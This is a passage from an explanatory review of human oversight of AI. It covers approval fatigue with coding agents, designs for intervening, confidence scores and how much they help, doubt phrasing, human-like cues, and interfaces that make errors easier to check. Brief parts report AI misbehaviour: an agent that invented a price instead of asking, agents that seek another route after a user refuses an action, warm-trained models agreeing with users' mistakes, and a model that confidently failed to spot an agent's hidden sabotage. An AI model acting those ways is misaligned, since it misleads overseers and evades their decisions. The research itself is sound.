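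Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation. She argued that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what is happening, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse by surrounding rare, important decisions with a stream of routine approvals.

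They cite research on automation in other fields, developers' accounts of losing concentration, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. They report no experiment of their own. The drop in refusals during Anthropic's test sessions fits their account of fatigue, but it doesn't measure lasting loss of skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at catching silent defects than people who rarely did. With only 36 participants, though, their study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

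Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that it is impossible. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but argue that no display can relieve a person's fatigue or give her expertise she lacks. A third is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require.

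Their remedies include changes to both the interface and the reviewer's job. An agent could work freely within set limits and stop for explicit verification before a consequential action. It could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes in one diff, so that the user reviews, say, ten related edits at once. Auditors could compare the agent's summaries with raw records of what it did, which might have exposed the missing item in the food order. Employers could rotate reviewers, schedule breaks, and avoid having people approve work they benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how fast reviewers give approval, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

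### Being able to intervene

Such proposals would replace constant approval with fewer, better chances to step in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly holds that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so a count of approvals alone could wrongly suggest that they had stopped supervising. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters,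 and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

However, the interruptions are only partly evidence that users caught errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would need more interruptions no matter how closely they watched.

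In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. Most wanted the agent to check with them before it touched critical code (65%) or when their instructions were ambiguous (57%). A request to approve a single command is a poor way to raise any of these issues.

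Designers have several alternatives. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision about a whole plan, and others that let the agent act freely inside an isolated workspace and ask the user only about actions outside it. Some systems let the user edit an action before approving it. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted this option, and also wanted to return to a faulty step, correct it, and have the agent continue from there.

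*Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents look for another route to the same goal after a refusal, so refusing an action may not be enough. This is helpful if the user objected only to the route, but if she objected to the goal, she needs a way to say so.

All of this depends on someone noticing that something is wrong, and a person who has left the agent to work alone can't interrupt it. The agent can sometimes stop itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The agent in the aquarium task made up an estimate when it couldn't find the youth price, although that was an obvious moment to ask.

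## Confidence scores and expressions of doubt

With a clear warning that the youth price was a guess, the aquarium agent's users would have known which number to check. Confidence scores could provide such a warning for every output. They would be most useful to an overseer with more outputs than she can study closely, such as a doctor with a hundred ECG readings to sign off. She could spend most of her time on the readings with the lowest scores.

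### What a calibrated score leaves out

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 70% of the outputs marked "70%" are correct. If the ECG software is perfectly calibrated and marks 80 readings "95%" and 20 readings "70%", about 76 of the first group and 14 of the second are correct.

| Confidence shown | Readings | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
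| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The scores direct the doctor to 20 of the 100 readings, which contain six of the ten errors. All 20 have the same score, so she can't use it to identify the six errors, and if she rejects all 20, she also throws out 14 correct readings. To tell them apart, she has to find a difference in the tracings themselves. The other four errors have the same score as the 76 remaining correct readings, so they look just as safe.

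She can use the score to work out how strong her own evidence must be to reject a reading. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she should reject a 70% reading only when what she sees in the tracing is at least 2.3 times as likely if the reading is wrong as if it is right (70 divided by 30). For a 95% reading, the figure is 19. If accepting an error is ten times as harmful as a needless rejection, the figures fall to 0.23 and 1.9. She should then reject 70% readings unless the tracing clearly supports them, but still accept 95% readings unless something looks wrong.

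A score can also be calibrated but useless. If the software marked all hundred readings "90%", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor wouldn't know which readings to check. Researchers often use AUC to measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The scores in the table have an AUC of 0.72, and marking everything "90%" gives 0.5.

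A real model's confidence scores can be nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer questions from a range of benchmarks. On the mixed set, its best confidence measure had an AUC of 0.81. But on 306 transcripts where it had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, none of the 39 measures they tried did noticeably better than chance. Recalibrating the scores cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 25 percentage points to about 5, but the AUC stayed near 0.5 because recalibration can't add information the scores lack.

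Xu and colleagues also used confidence to decide, question by question, whether to take the AI's answer or the one most people gave. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the best such rule was right on 69.3%. The gain was small because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the confidence scores identified those questions poorly.

### Following the score without deciding better

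*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of whether people use such scores well. Its 72 participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts in the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and years of education. They recorded their own guess, then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from each of five confidence bands, so participants saw many cases where the AI was unsure.

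Participants who did not see the AI's confidence score chose its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the score chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as better calibrated trust, although they measured reliance. The participants' final answers were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for people and the AI. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band. When the AI's confidence was high, most people already agreed with it, so following it more often changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people could see which answers to doubt, but their own guesses were no better.

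Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second AI without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling them so. This did not significantly change how often people chose the AI's answer or how accurate they were overall. But the second AI was almost as accurate as the first (83% against 84% on ordinary cases), so knowing marital status may not have been much of an advantage. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, the AI lacked the most important rating, and people who had it became much more accurate.

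The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. People also don't always respond to scores as these participants did. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes another experiment in which the confidence attached to each prediction barely affected trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy had more effect.

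### What readers infer from the wording

Chatbots usually give no percentage, so readers have to judge an answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information readers lose as a result. They took a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned internally to possible answers. Then they showed people the model's answer and explanation, without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The two experiments used exam and trivia questions and had 301 participants in total.

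The models' confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia. Readers' estimates had an AUC of about 0.6 on both. The models' confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it did not reach the readers.

Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Some of this is unsurprising, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to chatbots doing better would guess too high.

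In the second experiment, the models' answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some had a long explanation, some a short one and some none. Readers understood the phrases, and their confidence rose with each step. It also rose with length. Long explanations were more convincing than short ones, and short ones more convincing than a bare answer, but the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. (Both are low partly because the experimenters varied the phrases without regard to the model's real confidence.)

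Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed only the judgments where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For these, participants' estimates were more accurate and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across all the exam questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

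As in the income experiment, people who knew an answer was doubtful had no better answer to give. Knowing this could still help an overseer who can do something other than answer, such as pass the case to a specialist. No participant used an interface whose wording always matched the model's confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on such phrases over time.

People seem to treat an answer that expresses neither doubt nor confidence as fairly sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between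 phrases mean little.

### Doubt as a prompt to check

In those experiments, people mostly had to judge the answer from what was on the screen. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) let people look things up. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In two of those groups, half the answers opened with an expression of doubt, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

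| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Said they searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |

Doubt expressed in the first person made people agree with the AI less often and raised their accuracy by nearly nine points. Doubt expressed impersonally had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

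The gain in accuracy is surprising, because Kim and colleagues placed the doubt at random. It was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so it said nothing about where the errors were. Yet people seem to have become better at finding them. The published averages imply that participants accepted about 67% of wrong answers without any doubt and about 52% with first-person doubt, while they accepted nearly all right answers in both groups. (These are rough figures, because the averages come from a fitted statistical model.)

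The extra information must have come from outside the phrase, most likely from people's own checking. Participants in the first-person group said they searched the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. But they were about as accurate on the answers without doubt (73.6%) as on those with it (75.7%). Seeing some answers that expressed doubt may have made people warier of all of them.

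This is one of the few displays tested so far that reduced overreliance without much loss of correct acceptances. However, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so almost any extra checking was worthwhile. If a system that was right 95% of the time expressed doubt at random, people would waste a lot of effort and would probably learn to ignore the doubt. The phrase also did little more than undo the harm done by a poor AI, since people with no AI were at least as accurate and answered faster.

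Expressions of doubt in the first person lowered people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. This gives developers a commercial reason to leave out such expressions even where they help.

### Probabilities and written explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared numbers directly with prose. In one experiment, 100 university students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. In another, 80 students answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Each student saw one kind of display and ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The experimenters counted an error as corrected only if the student chose the right answer instead of the AI's wrong one.

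| Task and display | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students corrected 30 of 80 errors with probabilities and 13 of 80 with an explanation written by a language model. These counts are small because there were only 20 students per display and four errors per student. A test across all four AI displays in this experiment gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the displays made no difference, differences at least this large would turn up about one time in 18.

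The comparison is also flawed because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, and the two models' wrong answers may not have been equally easy to spot. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the AI displays.

The logic questions gave the opposite result. Students with written explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more errors than students with any other display. They scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone, so they achieved complementary performance. (The paper prints the same test result for error correction and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake, but separate comparisons between the displays support the gain in accuracy.)

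Probabilities may have failed on the logic questions because they were inaccurate. Cohen and colleagues report that the model, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students could also check an explanation in words against a question in words, which is harder to do with a visual pattern.

This result is hard to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where explanations made people less accurate on law-school questions when the AI was wrong. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues made their bad arguments match the good ones in style, while ChatGPT-5's bad arguments may have had flaws a careful student could see.

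Cohen and colleagues have since changed the paper's title and softened its claim. The current version concludes that the best display depends on the task. This conclusion fits the data better than a general preference for probabilities.

### Showing more than one answer

An interface can also convey doubt by showing the AI's alternative answers. Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. The AI's main answer was right on 46 of the 122 test questions.

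| AI's main answer | People alone | With the top two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| Wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |

Only the first gain is statistically significant (p = 0.213 for the second). When the AI's main answer was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. When they rejected its suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time.

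Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance. The 61% supports them, but the two gains are weaker evidence. The second gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7. The gains differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the display may have helped almost as much when the AI was wrong. Unlike the explanations given to Khanna and colleagues' medical students, the display did not measurably make people worse at those questions.

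The order of the answers also seems to have mattered. When participants got some hard reasoning and science questions wrong despite seeing the correct answer, that answer was often the second suggestion. Xu and colleagues suspect that people settled on the first suggestion and discounted the second. If so, even a display meant to express doubt can work much like a single recommendation.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed people ten answers from GPT-4 to the same question. With 19 participants, they found no statistically significant effects on trust. In interviews, some participants said that agreement among the answers made the model seem reliable. One participant even took differing answers as a sign of wide knowledge. Relying on agreement is reasonable up to a point, but a model can make the same mistake ten times.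 In Xu and colleagues' data, agreement among 20 answers was a moderately good sign of accuracy on the mixed questions but useless on the transcripts of suspicious behaviour.

### When people give a confident AI too little weight

People can also respond too weakly to a confidence score. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who checked factual claims with an AI that gave the probability that each claim was true. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the probability at 95%. When the AI was very confident, people using it were less accurate than the AI alone.

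This could be because the fact-checkers underestimated the AI's accuracy or because they overestimated the value of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues compared people's answers with those of an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule and found that people's overconfidence in their own information explained more of the gap. A display that only persuaded these people that the AI was reliable would have addressed the smaller problem.

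The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A confidence score should encourage this, since it frees time for harder cases. But a person who checks less and still overrides the AI will often replace a good answer with a poorly researched one.

Moehring describes a different pattern among more than 225 radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but on average it did not improve their accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the AI's predictions were confident, especially when it confidently predicted that a patient did not have the condition, and fell when its predictions were uncertain.

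The radiologists erred partly by giving the AI's opinion too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a radiologist and an AI each put the chance at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The AI's opinion adds nothing, so the chance is still 30%. If the radiologist counts the shadow twice, as though two separate tests had found it, she will put the chance at 62%. A calibrated score can mislead her this way because it doesn't show what evidence it is based on.

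One response is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy for fact-checking would do this and pass the uncertain claims to people, along with the AI's prediction. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the work, and very little from showing people the prediction. In a paper on the radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that either a person or the AI should usually decide a case alone, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes. Another response is to overstate the AI's confidence, which made people more accurate in an experiment mentioned in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* This might offset people's reluctance to follow good advice, but it would make things worse for those who already accept too much.

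Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about is safe only if it is rarely both confident and wrong. GPT-5-mini was right only 59% of the time on one of Xu and colleagues' sets of transcripts, which tested whether it could spot an agent's hidden sabotage, yet its confidence stayed high. A rule that let it decide those cases would have removed the human overseer where she was most needed.

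Cohen and colleagues show the trade-off on a small scale with visual puzzles. They calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. This rule would have accepted 23 more of the AI's right answers but corrected five fewer of its errors, so it would do more harm than good if missing an error were more than 4.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right answer.

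## Names, voices and other human-like cues

Unlike a confidence score, which can vary from one output to the next, a name or friendly voice is usually the same for right and wrong outputs, so operators can't use it to decide which ones to override. It can still affect how readily they accept outputs in general and how carefully they check them.

### A car called Iris

In 2014 Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested human-like cues on 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest rode in the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People said they trusted the self-driving car more when it had these features, and they blamed it less after a crash. But another driver caused the crash, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice a mistake by the car.

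In a 2016 study by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a person, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person would, these differences largely disappeared. Participants had less and less reason to trust the advice, because it was getting steadily worse rather than failing occasionally.

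### How a cue might change acceptance

*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-like cues into four classes. Perceptual cues are features such as a face or a cartoon avatar, and a voice fits here too. Linguistic cues are wording, such as "I", "please" or a warm tone, and a name can be grouped with them. Behavioural cues are actions, such as adapting to the user. Cognitive cues suggest thinking, as when a system appears to reflect or correct itself, whether or not it does. The reasoning in the hiring experiment was a cognitive cue because a model had rewritten it to sound like someone working things out.

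Any of these cues might make an overseer accept outputs more readily. A fluent voice or a display of thinking could make the system seem more competent. Warmth could make it seem well-meaning, so that she stops asking whether it is steering her. The cues could also make disagreement feel rude, leading her to accept answers she doubts. A record of the system's past errors could correct a false impression of competence, but it would do little for an overseer who feels awkward about disagreeing.

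Human-like cues can also make people more careful. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, first-person expressions of doubt had this effect. Xiao and colleagues write that people may feel uneasy or reject a system if it looks more human than its abilities justify, and advise designers to match the strength of the cues to the system's competence. This might produce a reasonable level of trust overall, but an overseer would still have to judge each output separately.

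### Ratings of trust

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and a chatbot. Participants asked about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the experimenters varied the chatbot's warmth and competence through its instructions. For the others, they varied its cognitive empathy (seeming to understand the user's state of mind) and affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings).

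The outcomes were ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows how much they rose when a trait went from its lowest level to its highest.

| Trait | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | 0.49 |

Competence raised trust in the chatbot far more than warmth did, but did not make it seem more human. Warmth also raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.4 points, some evidence that friendliness can make a chatbot seem more capable.

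People may have been right to trust the chatbot more when it seemed competent, since a chatbot instructed to seem incompetent probably gave worse answers. Kadambi and colleagues did not test whether anyone could spot a wrong answer, so their results show what raises trust on a questionnaire but not whether that rise makes people worse at overriding errors.

Ratings can change while behaviour stays the same. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people diagnosed fictional patients with help from an AI symptom checker. Participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard the AI agree or disagree, and chose again. The AI's wording was the same in both conditions, but its voice was flat and mechanical half the time and expressive the other half, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um".

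Participants rated the expressive voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent. The voice made no significant difference to how often they changed their diagnosis, how their confidence shifted, or how long they took to decide. They did respond to whether the AI agreed with them, changing their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when it disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed.

Participants found both voices fairly artificial, so a more convincing one might have had an effect. The estimate for changed diagnoses is also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The experimenters did not score whether diagnoses were correct, so the experiment can't show whether the voice affected people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

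People can follow an assistant's advice even when they rate it as unreliable. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Even people who had learned how far to rely on an assistant were unsure whether its false claims were honest mistakes or the result of malicious instructions. If warmth makes a system seem well-meaning, it could lead them to assume the mistakes were honest, though the experiment did not test this.

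### Six countries and a game with money

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) measured trust through behaviour as well as ratings. In the study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Each participant's chatbot had both, one or neither of two sets of human-like cues. The first set gave it a name, a human emoji, informal wording and uneven reply times. The second made it warm and empathetic, with follow-up questions about the user.

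With both sets of cues, people rated the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and wrote more to it, but they did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. They then played a game with real stakes in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The cues made no difference to this amount, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

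In Brazil, human-like cues raised people's stated trust in AI, but in Japan the name, emoji and informal style lowered it when the chatbot did not also have the warm manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of human-like design depend on culture. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because they made 108 comparisons, testing three versions of the chatbot against the plain one on six outcomes in each of six countries. About five would look significant by chance alone.

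The game also differs from oversight because participants who entrust points to a chatbot after a talk about food have no output to check. The researchers warn that medical or financial advice might produce different results. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a name and a friendly manner don't increase every kind of trust. Developers have a reason to add such cues anyway, since 76% of participants in an earlier experiment by the same team said they would prefer a chatbot that was more human-like than the one they had just used.

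### Right and wrong advice from a human-like adviser

Few experiments have given people both right and wrong advice, varied how human-like the adviser seemed, and recorded how people responded to each kind of advice. An experiment needs all three to show whether a cue changes how well people tell right advice from wrong or only how readily they accept advice.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three answers were right and three were wrong. Half of the participants had a warm chatbot, which had rewritten the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

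Yazan and colleagues estimated that a chatbot's warmth increased people's agreement with its wrong and right answers by almost the same amount. Under their statistical model, someone who would otherwise agree half the time would agree with a warm chatbot about 67% of the time when it was wrong and 66% when it was right. They conclude that warmth increases overreliance because the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.030). The effect for right answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

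Warmth therefore seems to have made people readier to accept answers without changing how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy or to whether people checked other sources. The greater readiness to accept answers is itself uncertain, because the effect on agreement was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = 0.077). Their statistical model also controlled for participants' trust in chatbots, as reported after the task. If warmth increased agreement by raising that trust, the model would have underestimated its effect.

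Participants' own habits probably mattered more than the chatbot's tone. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one), so comparing the warm chatbot with a colder one might have shown a larger effect.

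*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured discrimination more directly. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether offenders would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. They answered alone, saw advice from three AI systems, and answered again. For one group, each adviser had a name, a photograph of a face and a conversational style, while the other group saw plain advice.

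The table shows how often participants with a wrong initial answer switched when the AI majority was right, and how often those with a right initial answer kept it when the majority was wrong.

| Task | Advisers | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Plain | 65% | 38% |
| Income | Human-like | 64% | 43% |
| Reoffending | Plain | 43% | 68% |
| Reoffending | Human-like | 46% | 74% |
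| Dating | Plain | 48% | 58% |
| Dating | Human-like | 55% | 56% |

None of the differences is significant, and four of the six favour the human-like advisers. Each group had only about 30 people per task, so the margin of error for resisting wrong advice is at least 15 percentage points. The experimenters also recruited the group with human-like advisers after the plain group had finished. A moderate effect in either direction is therefore possible, but the results show no clear sign that faces and names made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

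This experiment also provides some evidence about social pressure. One participant said that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy". In the income task, people who felt more pressure from the human-like advisers switched their answers more often (a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.08 for plain advisers). The groups were small, however, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The link did not appear with human-like advisers in the other two tasks, and in the income task the human-like group reported slightly less pressure on average than the plain group.

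People's general ideas about AI may matter in addition to the design of a particular chatbot. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models had mental capacities, such as intentions.

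In a second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. They gave the same answer as Theta about 77% of the time after the companion video and 76% with no video, so seeing AI as a companion hardly affected reliance.

People who watched the machine video were especially reluctant to agree with self-contradictory answers. They accepted 57% of these, compared with 62% across all the groups. This reluctance could not have helped them much in the experiment, because the experimenters had made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers. With a real system, contradictions are probably a useful warning sign.

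### Warm models that make more mistakes

The experiments so far changed how a system presented its advice but kept the advice much the same. Training a model to be warm may also change its answers.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested five models released in 2024, including GPT-4o. They took about 3,700 replies from real conversations and had each one rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies and compared the warmer models with the original models on questions with known answers.

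The study measured the models' error rate and involved no human overseers. Errors rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The rise of 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract is well above these averages and presumably applies to particular models and conditions.

The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes. When a question included a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Sadness widened the gap even when the user stated no belief.

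Ibrahim and colleagues tested in several ways whether warmth caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style lost little or no reliability, and improved in some conditions, so the extra training alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. Instructing models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

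A human-like cue does more harm if it comes with lower accuracy than if it only changes how people respond, because operators may trust the software more when it makes more errors. Suppose ECG software misreads ten tracings in a hundred and a doctor accepts half of the errors, so five get through. If a friendly voice makes her accept 60% of errors, six get through. If training the software for warmth also makes it misread seven more tracings, about ten get through.

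A warm model's extra agreement with users could be especially harmful because it removes a prompt to reconsider. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study, participants almost never changed a diagnosis after the AI agreed with them, and their confidence rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. A doctor who wrongly suspects atrial fibrillation and tells a warm model so could therefore become surer of a diagnosis that a more neutral model would have questioned. No experiment described here has tested this whole sequence with real overseers.

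Warmth need not always reduce accuracy. The later journal version has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, and developers may be able to train newer models to be both warm and reliable. They could also have a model write its answer first and then rewrite it in a friendlier tone, much as Yazan and colleagues did. If rewriting left the content unchanged, the answers would be no less accurate, although people might still accept the friendlier versions more readily.

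## Interface changes meant to improve overrides

Most of the displays described so far give an overseer reasons to agree with the AI but don't help her find its errors. A friendly voice, for example, doesn't help a doctor find a misread tracing. Finding an error still takes the overseer nearly as much work as doing the task herself, which is probably the best-supported explanation of why displays fail. It implies that a better display would make errors easier to find.

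### The cost of checking a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice, though often an unconscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, and they accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. In this view, explanations did little to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. In Bansal and colleagues' law-school questions, for example, participants had to follow a difficult passage and then an argument about it.

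Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, which they could make harder by making them larger. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as unaided people in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by following the path, which is much quicker than searching a large maze.

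In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. Four out of five suggestions were right, so distrusting all of them more probably wouldn't have made people more accurate. The path seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

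The same information did not help when it was harder to use. Other participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation.

In another experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. But the highlighted path reduced overreliance more than two and a half times as much as the fifty-fold increase in the bonus did, measured on the scale of the statistical models. For an employer whose reviewers miss errors, making suggestions easier to check may be a better investment than stronger incentives.

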